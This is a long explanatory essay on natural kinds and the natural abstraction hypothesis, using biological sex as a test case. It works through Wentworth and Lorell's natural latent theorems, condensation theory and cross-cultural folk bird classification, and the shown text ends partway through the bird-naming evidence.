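# Natural abstractions and the category of sex: are some categories discovered rather than stipulated?

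## What does it mean for a category to be discovered rather than stipulated?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world's structure leads very different minds to form roughly the same concepts. If it is right, some categories are discovered, and minds studying the same world independently would find them. Other categories are stipulated. A tax band, for example, exists because a government decided which incomes fall into it. Philosophers have argued about this difference for nearly two centuries, mostly using the term "natural kinds" for categories that group things by real similarities and so support prediction and explanation.

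Biological sex is a much disputed test of the idea. Sex is the biological division into female and male, while gender covers the social roles, identities and expectations that people link to it. Those who regard sex as a discovered category say that it predicts many traits that are not used to assign it. Critics answer that the markers of sex sometimes do not match within one body, that many of the average differences between the sexes are small, and that people draw category boundaries to suit human purposes. Both sides rely on the word "discovered", so it needs a clear definition before the evidence can support either view.

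### Word, boundary and pattern

Arguments about categories tend to confuse three things: a word, which is only a label; a boundary, which is the rule for what the word covers; and a pattern in the world, which is how traits do or don't go together. The boundary may follow the pattern or ignore it. In nineteenth-century commerce and law, whales counted as fish, but in natural history they did not. Merchants and naturalists used the same word, "fish", but drew its boundary differently. The pattern was the same for both, since whales breathe air and suckle their young however people classify them.

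People make the words for categories and largely choose the boundaries, but it doesn't follow that they make the patterns. Nor does it follow from a pattern being real that it dictates one exact boundary and one word. Whether a choice of boundary can be a mistake is a separate dispute. In *Cognitive Kinds*, the philosopher Khalidi (2023) uses "kind" for something in the world and "category" for the concept that people have of it. He warns that nobody can compare a category directly with the world, because people only reach the world through their categories, but they can check how well a category lets them generalise, explain and predict.

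A precise definition is not evidence that a category was discovered. A birth certificate settles whether someone was born on an even-numbered day of the month, but we can't infer anything else about people from their membership in that category. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, gives the example of things that are both round and green, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. They have nothing in common beyond the two properties in the definition.

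A stipulated category can also support predictions. Marriage is stipulated, since law and custom decide who counts as married. But Khalidi notes that in many societies, unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. Researchers had to discover these differences, which are not part of the definition of marriage. So it helps to ask whether a category, stipulated or not, carries information beyond its definition.

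### Three traits and two hidden groups

An invented example shows what it means for a category to carry information. There are 2,000 people, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and three yes-or-no traits. Each trait occurs in 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Within each group the traits are independent, so members of A who have the first trait are no more likely than other members of A to have the second.

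An observer who has never heard of the groups meets one of these people. The chance that this person has the third trait is 0.50, since 900 members of A and 100 members of B have it. The observer then sees that the person has the first two traits. In group A, 810 people have both (90% of 90% of 1,000), and in group B only 10 do. Of these 820 people, 729 from A and 1 from B also have the third trait, so the chance has risen to 730 in 820, or about 0.89.

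| What the observer knows about the person | Chance of the third trait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Born on an even-numbered day | 0.50 |
| Has the first trait | 0.82 |
| Has the first two traits | 0.89 |
| Belongs to group A | 0.90 |
| Belongs to group A and has the first two traits | 0.90 |

The traits don't affect one another. The first two raise the chance of the third only because they are evidence about which group a person belongs to. Of the 820 people who have both, 810 (almost 99%) come from A. Knowing whether someone was born on an even-numbered day leaves the chance of the third trait at 0.50. It also doesn't change the link between the traits, since among people born on even-numbered days the first two still raise the chance of the third to 0.89.

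Group membership in this example is a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe. The three traits go together across the whole population but not within group A, where the chance of having the third trait is 0.90 whether a person has both of the other traits, one of them or neither. Statisticians call this conditional independence, which means that two things give no further information about each other once a third is known. Two barometers in the same town rise and fall together, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns next to nothing about one of them by reading the other. This condition is one of the starting points for the mathematics of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Real traits seldom meet it exactly. Tall women tend to have longer feet than short women, so height still helps predict shoe size even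 when a person's sex is known.

If we plot the example with one axis for each trait, the 2,000 people fall on the eight corners of a cube. The corner for people with all three traits and the opposite corner, for people with none, hold 730 people each. The other six corners hold 90 each. Anyone looking at this plot would see two clusters, even if they had never heard of A and B.

In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, imagines a space with a dimension for every trait, so that each object is a single point. Birds form a cluster, with robins and sparrows near the middle and penguins and ostriches further out. On his account, the cluster existed before the concept, which people formed by observing it. A definition is then meant to lead a listener to the right cluster, and "feathered flying things" does that well enough for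 birds, even though penguins do not fly.

The cube example illustrates the same point. Requiring all three traits for membership in A would exclude 271 of its 1,000 members, while a rule of "at least two out of three" sorts 972 of each group correctly. The two groups still exist even though no single trait is necessary or sufficient for membership.

A sceptic could object to how Yudkowsky measures distance, though. He arranges the birds so that the distances between them match, as nearly as possible, the similarity that humans perceive. A different measure, or a different choice of traits as dimensions, would move the points and might change the clusters.

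### Which traits count?

Khalidi, in *Are Sexes Natural Kinds?*, raises an old worry from the American philosopher W. V. Quine that similarity is subjective and has no strict criteria, and that in some sense everything is similar to everything else. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the worry more precise with an invented colour, "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions give conflicting predictions for emeralds first examined from 2100 onward. Almost everyone feels sure that green is a genuine property and grue is contrived, but it is hard to say what makes this so.

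Khalidi claims only a partial answer: basic properties are justified indirectly, when the kinds built from them let people generalise and predict, and scientists have often dropped the properties they started with. This is enough to reject an ordinary bad choice of traits, but not grue, which is defined to fit every observation so far as well as green does. The puzzle applies as much to gold and gravity as to any contested category, though, so it gives no special reason to doubt the contested ones.

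William Whewell, an English polymath who wrote on the philosophy of science in the 1830s and 1840s, had a more practical check. He called a classification artificial when its makers picked one or a few traits in advance, as in the sorting of plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. Little else follows from a plant's having two stamens. Khalidi explains that botanists have kept the category of flowering plants, or angiosperms, because they can infer other traits from it, such as that a plant's stamens have two pairs of pollen sacs and that its seeds contain a tissue that feeds the embryo.

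In *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds*, Ward explains Whewell's maxim that arrangements based on different sets of traits should coincide. The botanist Augustin Pyramus de Candolle held that plants fall into the same major groups whether compared by their organs of nutrition or of reproduction. Whewell looked for the same agreement among minerals, which one school sorted by outward character and a rival school by chemistry. Ward adds that if the same groups of fish stand out by jaw structure and by gills, they will still be clusters in a space that includes both traits.

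This partly answers the sceptic, because if the choice of traits produced the groups, two unrelated choices should produce different groups. But Whewell wanted agreement among sortings by traits that matter to the science in question, not among arbitrary sortings. Judgement is still needed to decide which traits those are.

He also looked for gaps by lining objects up by some property and checking whether the sequence ran smoothly or jumped. In Whewell's telling, Michael Faraday did away with a supposed division between conductors and "electrics" by showing that the cases shade into one another. A few objects in between don't close a gap, just as two forests on two hills remain two forests when some trees are scattered on the plain between them.

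### What keeps the traits together

Essentialists explain why certain traits cluster by saying that each natural kind has an essence, a property that all of its members have and nothing else has, usually one that lies inside the thing and is too small to see. The standard example is water, whose molecular structure makes it water and explains how it looks and behaves. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave this view its modern form in the 1970s. Even critics such as Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, accept that it explains clustering very well where an essence exists.

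Few biological categories have essences. Khalidi points out that no set of genes is found in every member of a species and in no other organism. Membership also depends on ancestry, which is not intrinsic to the organism, and while two species are separating there are often individuals intermediate between them. The philosopher Michael Devitt still defends essences. He argues that generalisations about a species hold reliably, so something intrinsic and probably genetic must make them hold, since he sees no other explanation. Slater replies that Devitt has assumed what he needs to show, because a cluster of traits need not have a single explanation, and even if it does, that explanation need not be an essence.

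The leading alternative comes from Richard Boyd, who proposed around 1990 that many natural kinds are "homeostatic property clusters", which are sets of traits that often occur together because some mechanism keeps bringing them together. No single trait is required for membership. For a species, the mechanisms are genetic, developmental and evolutionary, and together they keep most members alike.

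Critics think Boyd asked for too much. Slater gives the example of elementary particles. An up quark has a fixed charge, spin and mass, none of these derives from the others, and no mechanism seems to hold them together. He requires only that a cluster of properties be stable, whatever the reason. Khalidi still requires causal links between the properties, but not a mechanism that maintains an equilibrium, since biological kinds are often in flux and several causes may contribute. On his looser account, certain traits tend to bring about others, so an observer who finds a few of them can infer the rest. He calls such kinds "nodes in causal networks" and argues that female and male animals qualify. The account also covers viruses. Brigandt reports in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'* that Khalidi treats the traits of a virus as stages of a life cycle,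 each leading to the next, with no separate mechanism behind them.

For this question, these theories are closer than they look. Boyd, Slater and Khalidi all allow clusters with exceptions, and none of them would base a prediction on traits that occur together only by chance.

### Human aims, and three tests

A different objection, from Brigandt, is that nature contains so many divisions that human aims have to determine which ones matter and where their boundaries lie. He includes ethical and political aims, and he would stop using the term "natural kind" because it hides these aims. David Ludwig, whom Brigandt discusses, would stop using it because once researchers know that a category picks out a stable cluster or a node in a causal network, they learn nothing more by asking whether it is also a natural kind.

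Brigandt's argument is strong on where a category's boundaries fall but weaker on the patterns behind it. People with different aims may attend to different patterns and draw boundaries in different places, but their aims do not make the traits cluster. Social categories are a partial exception, because the way people treat a category's members can itself produce a pattern, as is probably the case with marriage.

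Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, also makes natural kinds depend on inquirers, but her view comes much closer to treating them as discovered. She defines natural kinds as the categories that serve us well and would also serve agents with a wide range of other aims and abilities. The category of animals born on a Tuesday doesn't qualify, because it would serve hardly any of these agents. Because many traits cluster in the same individuals, inquirers with quite different aims need the same categories, as liquid from all over a bottle has to pass through its neck. She calls the view anti-realist because the range of agents is still relative to us, but which categories count as natural kinds depends very little on what any one inquirer wants. The natural abstraction hypothesis is closely related to this idea.

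Ludwig's advice is worth taking. We can ask three plainer questions about a category instead of seeking a single verdict on whether it is natural.

One test of whether a category is discovered is whether it predicts traits that nobody used to define it. Khalidi mentions the charge that psychologists have defined intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, in which case the test cannot fail and its success shows nothing. Similarly, someone who sorts newborns by their genitals cannot count genital differences as a successful prediction. The size of the improvement in prediction also matters. A category that raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.89 has a stronger claim to be discovered than one that raises it to 0.51.

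One sign that a category is discovered is that independent observers arrive at it. This test applies Whewell's idea of agreement between classifications to different observers rather than different sets of traits. The agreement is evidence only to the extent that the observers are independent. People who share teachers can share errors, as physicians did when they long accepted the four humours, which scientists later abandoned. People may also share biases. Khalidi cites research in which children and adults assume that members of a kind share a hidden nature, and other work that finds the same habit applied to ethnicity and class. Agreement among humans might therefore reflect something about humans, but that explanation would be less plausible if minds built very differently also agreed.

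If researchers know what causes a category's traits to occur together, they can say where the pattern should extend to unexamined cases and where it should break down. Without a known cause, a correlation found in one sample may not hold in the next. Still, a category doesn't need a known cause right away. Brigandt gives the example of psychiatric disorders whose origin is unknown or disputed, but whose symptoms psychiatrists remain convinced indicate a real condition. For quarks, if Slater is right, there may be no further cause that holds the traits together.

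## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim, and what has been proved?

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021 as three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, we need only the gear's angle of rotation. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people already use in everyday thought, such as trees and cars. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries.

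He expects good summaries to exist because of chaos. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, each collision magnifies any small error in an observer's knowledge of their starting positions, until the observer has no idea where any ball is. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of balls or the volume of the box. Those three quantities are all the observer can still use to predict the state of the box much later.

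Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical. Researchers could simulate a physical system in detail, work out which information about one part bears on distant parts, and check whether that information is compact and whether people would recognise it. He treats convergence as more mathematical because he hopes to prove which minds learn which summaries. He expects, however, to need experiments to find the right theorems. Convergence concerns how minds work internally, so two systems that made identical predictions using entirely different concepts would count against it.

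Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be discrete. He doesn't expect to find a continuous range of concepts of a tree, each differing from the next by an arbitrarily small amount, though people who have never encountered snow may have no concept of it. He compares this to running several clustering programs on points that form six clumps. The programs will place the edges slightly differently, but each will find the six clumps or one of a few coarser groupings. As evidence, he points out that people can usually learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if every conceivable grouping of things were a candidate for its meaning. He also thinks people are bad at defining their own concepts, so two people can define "tree" slightly differently and still have the same concept.

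*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the hypothesis into nine smaller claims, and one of its examples shows why discreteness needs a separate claim. An engineer might describe a gear by its rotation speed and temperature. Another mind could track a single combination of the two, such as the speed squared times the temperature, and there are infinitely many such combinations. If minds were equally likely to use any of them, they would draw on the same information but hardly ever share a concept.

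The hypothesis appeals to alignment researchers because people care about things like trees and other people rather than the positions of particles, so an AI system's designers have to express its goals in concepts the system has. If the hypothesis is true, capable systems will have many of our concepts, and researchers could look for them inside a system and use them to specify what they want. Even then, Wentworth points out, a system that understood exactly what "a strawberry on a plate" means might do terrible damage in getting one there. Other researchers doubt that concepts such as justice, which may depend heavily on accidents of human evolution, are natural in the way that the concept of a tree is.

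### Same predictions, different concepts

Two minds can make all the same predictions without sharing any concepts. Quine popularised the related point that theories can agree on every observation and still differ completely in their explanations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents that make the same predictions can be sure of translating between their concepts.

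They call the agents Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, which could be the readings of two barometers in the same town. Alice explains the readings with one latent variable and Bob with another. They give the same probability to every combination of readings, and they agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Each agent's latent variable, written Λ, also has to account for the whole connection between the two observations. This last condition is mediation:

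P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The two observations are conditionally independent given Λ. Air pressure at least approximately mediates between the barometers, and group membership mediates between the three traits in the earlier example of 2,000 people.

Redundancy is the condition that either observation is enough to work out the latent variable. For some functions f₁ and f₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

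Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle shows its colour. They call a latent variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete copy of X₁ always mediates, but it carries too much information, while a constant carries none and is always redundant because we can work it out without looking at anything. To meet both conditions, a natural latent has to contain everything that the two observations share and nothing that appears in only one of them.

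Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the result of a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one of the observations. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ.

In the example of the 2,000 people, group membership has no mediation error but a large redundancy error. Before seeing any traits, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether someone belongs to group A or group B. Seeing one trait lets the observer guess correctly 90% of the time, but still leaves 0.47 bits. If each person had ten such traits, split into two batches of five, either batch alone would leave only about 0.04 bits. Group membership is therefore much closer to being a natural latent over batches of traits than over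 single traits.

### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is about two latent variables that may come from different models. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant between them, then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

To see why, suppose we learn the value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate Λ′ from either one, and both calculations always give the same answer. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies. So once we know Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

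When the conditions hold approximately, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after learning Λ has an upper limit:

uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The redundancy error counts twice because neither X₁ nor X₂ has to determine Λ′ perfectly. The mediation error accounts for information that the observations share but Λ lacks. Small failures of the conditions therefore lead to only a small loss in translation.

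A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator, the least anyone could know and still explain how the observations are connected. As a mediator, it also determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest of those. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observations, each latent determines the other, so their concepts carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature do.

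The next theorem is about translation. Under the assumptions above, Alice is guaranteed to be able to express her latent variable in terms of Bob's, whatever his model, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half is the corollary about the smallest mediator. For the "only if" half, Bob's latent variable could simply be a copy of X₁. This copy counts as a mediator, because once we know X₁, we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. The guarantee must cover this case, so X₁ alone must determine Alice's latent variable. Bob could equally well have copied X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

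The guarantee covers translation in only one direction. If Bob's latent variable combines the air pressure with the price of tin, Alice can work out the pressure from it, but nobody could recover the price of tin from Alice's variable.

### A gas and a coin

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. Take a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a sealed container, and let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two separate chunks of it, down to the position and velocity of every molecule. The temperature of an ideal gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so either chunk is enough to estimate it, as the redundancy condition requires. Even a cube of ordinary air 0.03 millimetres across contains roughly a trillion molecules, enough to give the temperature to about one part in a million. The mediation condition is also met, because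 chaos scrambles the other details until two chunks that aren't too close together have almost nothing in common except their temperature.

Suppose that Alice thinks in degrees, while Bob has never heard of temperature and thinks in average energy per molecule. Each can convert the other's concept into their own. Or suppose that Bob remembers every molecule in the left-hand chunk instead of using a summary. His latent variable is still a mediator, so it determines Alice's temperature, although she would have to average over the molecules' velocities to find it.

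Wentworth and Lorell argue the gas case informally, but they calculate the errors for a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂.

The coin's bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches will usually have the same majority and are likely to disagree only when the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the doubtful cases lie between about 0.47 and 0.53, a range to which Carol gives a probability of 0.06. The majority has nearly one bit of uncertainty inside that range and almost none outside it. This suggests a redundancy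 error of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

| Uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch | Bits |
|---|---|
| Before any flips | 1 |
| After seeing only the second batch | 0.058 |
| After learning the coin's bias: upper limit from the theorem | 0.12 |
| After learning the coin's bias: calculated directly | about 0.04 |

The theorem's limit is the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice 0.058, for a total of 0.116. That is about three times the true figure, but it doesn't depend on special knowledge of coins. The same limit would hold for any other latent variable that made the two batches independent.

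The majority result is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Knowing that heads came up more often leaves the bias anywhere between roughly a half and one, so one batch still helps a lot in predicting the other. The exact bias isn't redundant, because no batch of 1,000 flips is enough to work out its tenth decimal place. In a similar example with a die, Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent over two large batches of rolls. How good the approximation is depends on how finely we round the bias. If we round it more coarsely, one batch is nearly always enough to work it out, but the rounded value explains less of the connection between the batches.

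### Two latent variables behind one category

Wentworth's example of a latent variable is the typical genome of a species of tree. Once we know that genome and some general background, studying one tree of the species reveals little more about another, so the genome mediates between trees. The genome is also roughly redundant, because we can work it out from any moderately large sample of the trees. Botanists could infer that such a variable existed long before anyone could sequence DNA to find its value, because something had to be making the trees so alike.

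The species of one particular tree is a latent variable over a different set of observations, such as that tree's bark, leaves and cones. It may satisfy the two conditions less well than the genome does. A few hybrids make it harder to say what species some trees belong to, but they hardly change what we learn about the species from a thousand ordinary specimens. Similarly, what the females of a species have in common is one latent variable, and the sex of a given individual is another. Evidence that one of them is natural isn't necessarily evidence that the other is.

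### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply only where a natural latent exists, and often none does. An exact natural latent is a fact that we can work out with certainty from either observation and that accounts for the whole connection between them. Women's height and foot length are too loosely linked to have one, because no informative fact can be worked out exactly from each. Alice might explain the correlation by overall body size, which could account for it well enough. But neither height nor foot length alone tells her overall size, so nothing guarantees that she could recover it from whatever concept Bob uses instead. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

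The agents must also make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about everything else, but the error terms don't cover disagreement about these two observations. This condition is hard for real minds to meet, because they learn from different samples and make different mistakes. Bob's model must also explain the whole connection between the observations, so the theorems don't apply to him if he has never noticed that the barometers move together.

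In 2023, when the theory was at an earlier stage, Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a harder problem, which is that the results depend on how we divide up the world. Suppose that two particles on a line are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. The position of either particle shows which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass also shows which side the particles are on, but the distance has no information in common with it, so the redundant information disappears even though the particles are the same.

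Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide things up. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat neighbouring patches of space and time as the units, and it would be perverse to use variables that mix five distant patches. How we describe the inside of each patch makes no difference to the theorem. One critic answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable, and doubted that all reasonable changes of description could be broken down into local ones. Wentworth's reply works fairly well for gases and barometers but is less useful for the traits of an organism. An anatomist could count a skeleton as one trait or as 206, and the example of the ten traits showed that grouping can decide whether a latent variable is close to redundant.

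The three critics also objected that these results are about information, not about how minds represent it. Some codes are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A message in such a code contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Bob's concepts might determine Alice's in the same way, so that a translation is guaranteed to exist but she can't find it. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and said he was working on it. It still applies to the 2025 theorems, which are also about information, and Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle".

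Much of the earlier work relied on what Wentworth called the telephone theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. As a message passes along a chain, information about the original can be lost but never gained, so the amount left must eventually level off. From then on, the chain passes on the remaining information almost perfectly, and Wentworth took this information to be the natural abstraction. But the theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance, and Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that most useful concepts don't last that long. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise long before it could affect another galaxy. The 2025 results address this complaint because they apply to two ordinary observations at any distance, with explicit error bounds.

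Other parts of the early programme were less successful. Wentworth had hoped to prove that natural abstractions lead to a convenient family of probability distributions. By the time of the critique, he had found that his proof was wrong, and he thought it 80% likely that the statement was false too. He had also suggested that the theory more or less proved that summaries of distant systems are small. When the critics objected, he conceded that he had been overexcited and that the claim is arguably not true in general. They also worried that his project to test an empirical hypothesis had produced no major experiments almost two years after he announced it. Wentworth said that he had run some simple checks on small neural networks, and that he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than build a defensible case.

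The biggest gap between the theorems and the hypothesis is that nobody has proved that agents will learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove only what holds if an agent has one, though they give two reasons to expect that agents will. A mind with limited capacity has to compress what it knows when it predicts one thing from another, and a natural latent is the smallest summary that is enough for the prediction. A mind that has to cope with faulty or missing inputs needs information that it can get from several sources, and a natural latent contains all the information of that kind. Wentworth has also argued that the alternatives are impractical. For example, a mind could in theory simulate a gas molecule by molecule, but it would need vastly more computing power or data. These reasons are sensible, but a proof would have to show how much data and computation a learner needs to find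 a natural latent. Whether real learners converge has to be tested with evidence from human cultures and from separately trained neural networks.

### Do natural abstractions depend on the observer?

In conversation with Wentworth, a critic raised the more basic objection that pressure is useful to us because we are large and care about large things. An agent that cared only about the position of one molecule would have no use for pressure.

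Wentworth denied that caring about the molecule would make much difference. Because of chaos, ordinary measurements of a gas don't help us predict where one molecule will be some time later any better than we could from the pressure, volume and temperature. An agent can't just choose which facts to track, because its observations limit what it can tell apart. The critic replied that natural abstractions must then depend on the observer's senses, and that an agent with different senses might have different abstractions. Wentworth agreed.

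This is a significant concession, since the simplest form of the hypothesis is about the world and not about observers. Wentworth replies that the dependence fades as agents become more capable. He compares some goals to a board game in which the players learn how to win only late in the game. Until then, their best strategy is to gather resources and information that would help under almost any rules. An agent with goals like this benefits from learning many abstractions and picking up new ones as needed. Such agents also overcome the limits of their senses. Human eyes can't see infrared light, but people built thermal cameras and now use the concept of infrared without difficulty.

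One reader objected that noticing a pattern in the world is easier than understanding someone else's concept, which may depend on many others we lack. The reader also doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally arrive at the concept of a kosher animal. That seems right, but a visiting anthropologist would soon need the concept to predict what people in an observant household eat. Wentworth accepts that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural when enough influential agents use it. Marriage, discussed earlier, is probably an example.

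Another critic invented a game to show that goals alone can change concepts. Each player moves around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, changing their colours. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores for black pixels in the middle and white ones around the edge. Both see the same grid, and both must use programs too short to include a separate instruction for every pixel. The first player will develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second will develop "middle" and "edge".

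A defender of the hypothesis replied that if both players used the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. A simpler reply is that the pixels start in a random arrangement, so the colour of one gives no information about the colour of another, and no natural latent connects the pixels of the top half. That region matters only because of the scoring rule. The game shows that minds sometimes need stipulated categories, which supporters of the hypothesis don't deny. The game would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if the board contained a real pattern and the two players summarised it in incompatible ways.

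Wentworth thinks that values influence which natural abstractions a mind uses but not which ones are available. An alien who could see the Earth but had no interest in its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, just like an alien who had never seen the Earth. A critic offered a harder case from American law, under which landowners once owned the space above their land without limit. Once aeroplanes arrived, landowners could have forbidden flights overhead, so lawmakers redrew the boundary. To the critic, this showed that concepts change to suit people's purposes. Wentworth thinks the old definition was bad, and people had to repair it when a new situation exposed the fault. His reading is hard to accept, because no pattern in the air marks the height at which ownership ends, so it is unclear what natural abstraction the old definition was failing to capture.

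The critic who raised the example of pressure later suggested defining natural abstractions as the summaries that serve most observers well on average. This closely resembles Franklin-Hall's account of natural kinds, described earlier, and also requires deciding which observers to count. The definition is useful only to the extent that the summaries that serve different observers overlap, which researchers would have to measure.

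### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable that accounts for everything a set of observations has in common. Human concepts are more complicated because they overlap and nest. A robin, for example, is also a bird and an animal. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published a theory called condensation, which deals with many latent variables together and has much the same aim as Wentworth's. *Condensation* (Demski 2025) introduces the theory through Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about encoding information when all of it must be encoded. That kind of compression mixes all the information together. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski 2026) explains that condensation also saves space, but sorts the information into separate pieces, so that answering a typical question takes only a few of them.

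*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) works through an example with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters grouped into two pairs. One model predicts each point from all the points before it. A second has a latent variable for the centre of each pair, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. To score a model, we choose some of the points and add up the information in every variable that contributes to them. The closer this total is to the information in the points themselves, the better the score. The first model gets a perfect score on all 36 points together but very bad scores on most smaller sets, because a point late in the sequence depends on everything before it. The second model does well on most sets, though not perfectly, because a single point gives only a rough idea of where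 the centre of its cluster is.

Eisenstat proved that if two models have perfect scores on every set of observations, their concepts match, and each concept in one determines its counterpart in the other. A "concept" here is a latent variable together with all the broader ones above it, so the concept of a cluster includes the pair that the cluster belongs to. A perfect score requires that we can recover each latent variable from any single observation it contributes to, which is the redundancy condition again. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem, and that any natural latent yields a condensation with up to twice the error.

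*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) says the theory claims, roughly, that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data, and that agents who carve the data up well enough will agree on it. How closely they agree depends on how well they carve it up. Eisenstat has a second theorem for imperfect scores, but information can then leak between neighbouring concepts, and the two models match less closely.

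It is also unclear how much of the world the theory covers. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, gives an example where each observation is the sum of two biased dice rolls, and calls for less artificial examples. Visual scenes are difficult because information about different parts of a scene can mix. A model might have one latent variable for the rough shape of a tree and another for a branch. These stay separate if the tree is much bigger than the branch, since we can then work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch, but the information about them mixes if they are closer in size.

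A random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step, has structure at every scale and no gaps between the scales. We can model it by recording its height near the middle, then doing the same for each half, and so on. A model that split the path at slightly different places would be just as good. A few variables in one model are enough to give a good estimate of each variable in the other, but the variables don't match one to one. Two minds that used these models could understand each other, but they wouldn't have the same concepts, and there would be a whole range of equally good models between theirs. Wentworth's expectation that natural abstractions are discrete therefore looks much safer where the world has gaps, as it does between clusters, than where one scale runs into the next.

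## Do human cultures arrive at the same categories independently?

Animals and colours make a good test of convergence. The animals in one valley mostly fall into species with clear gaps between them, but colours shade into one another. If peoples with little or no contact have names for the same species, they may be responding to those gaps. If they also divide up colours in similar ways, something other than gaps must explain the agreement. Cultures are only partly independent observers, since neighbours borrow words and all people share human senses and needs.

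### Names for animals

In the late 1920s Ernst Mayr, later a leading evolutionary biologist, went to New Guinea to collect birds. For each kind of bird, he wrote down the Latin name and the name that local hunters gave him. He recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that he collected 137 species at his first site, and that the hunters had 136 names for them because they used the same name for two drab green warblers.

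Mayr was speaking decades after the event, but a published comparison gave a similar result. In 1966 Jared Diamond compared the animal names of the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands, with the species zoologists recognise. *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) reports that he found an almost perfect match between these species and the Fore's lower-level categories of vertebrates.

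Brent Berlin and other anthropologists went further and argued that people everywhere sort living things into the same few ranks. *Folkbiology in endangered languages* (Stringer, 2024) illustrates these ranks with the series animal, bird, goose, snow goose and lesser snow goose. The rank of "goose", which Berlin called generic, contains the smallest groups that people can recognise without a close look. When asked what an animal is, people usually give a name from this rank first.

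Stringer also describes an experiment, discussed by Berlin, in which American students sorted unfamiliar bird skins from the Peruvian Amazon, with two or three skins of each species. The students reliably produced the same groups as biologists and as the Huambisa and Aguaruna, the local peoples who had supplied the birds.

Wilson and Kemp tested the match more formally by comparing the generic bird names of three unrelated languages with a 1974 checklist of the world's birds. They counted a name as a perfect match if it covered exactly the local members of one species, genus, family or order on the checklist.

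| Language | Where people speak it | Generic bird names | Perfect matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anindilyakwa | Groote Eylandt, Australia | 77 | 55 (71%) |
| Tlingit | South-east Alaska | 86 | 76 (88%) |
| Zapotec | Oaxaca, Mexico | 68 | 51 (75%) |

The Anindilyakwa name *yukwurrijija* fails the test because it covers two kites, an eagle and one falcon, but not another of the same genus as that falcon.

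These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because a name for a single species matches automatically. Tlingit scores highest, but its 86 names cover only 130 species, so at least 42 of those names must apply to just one species each. Such a name still shows that speakers tell the species apart from its relatives.

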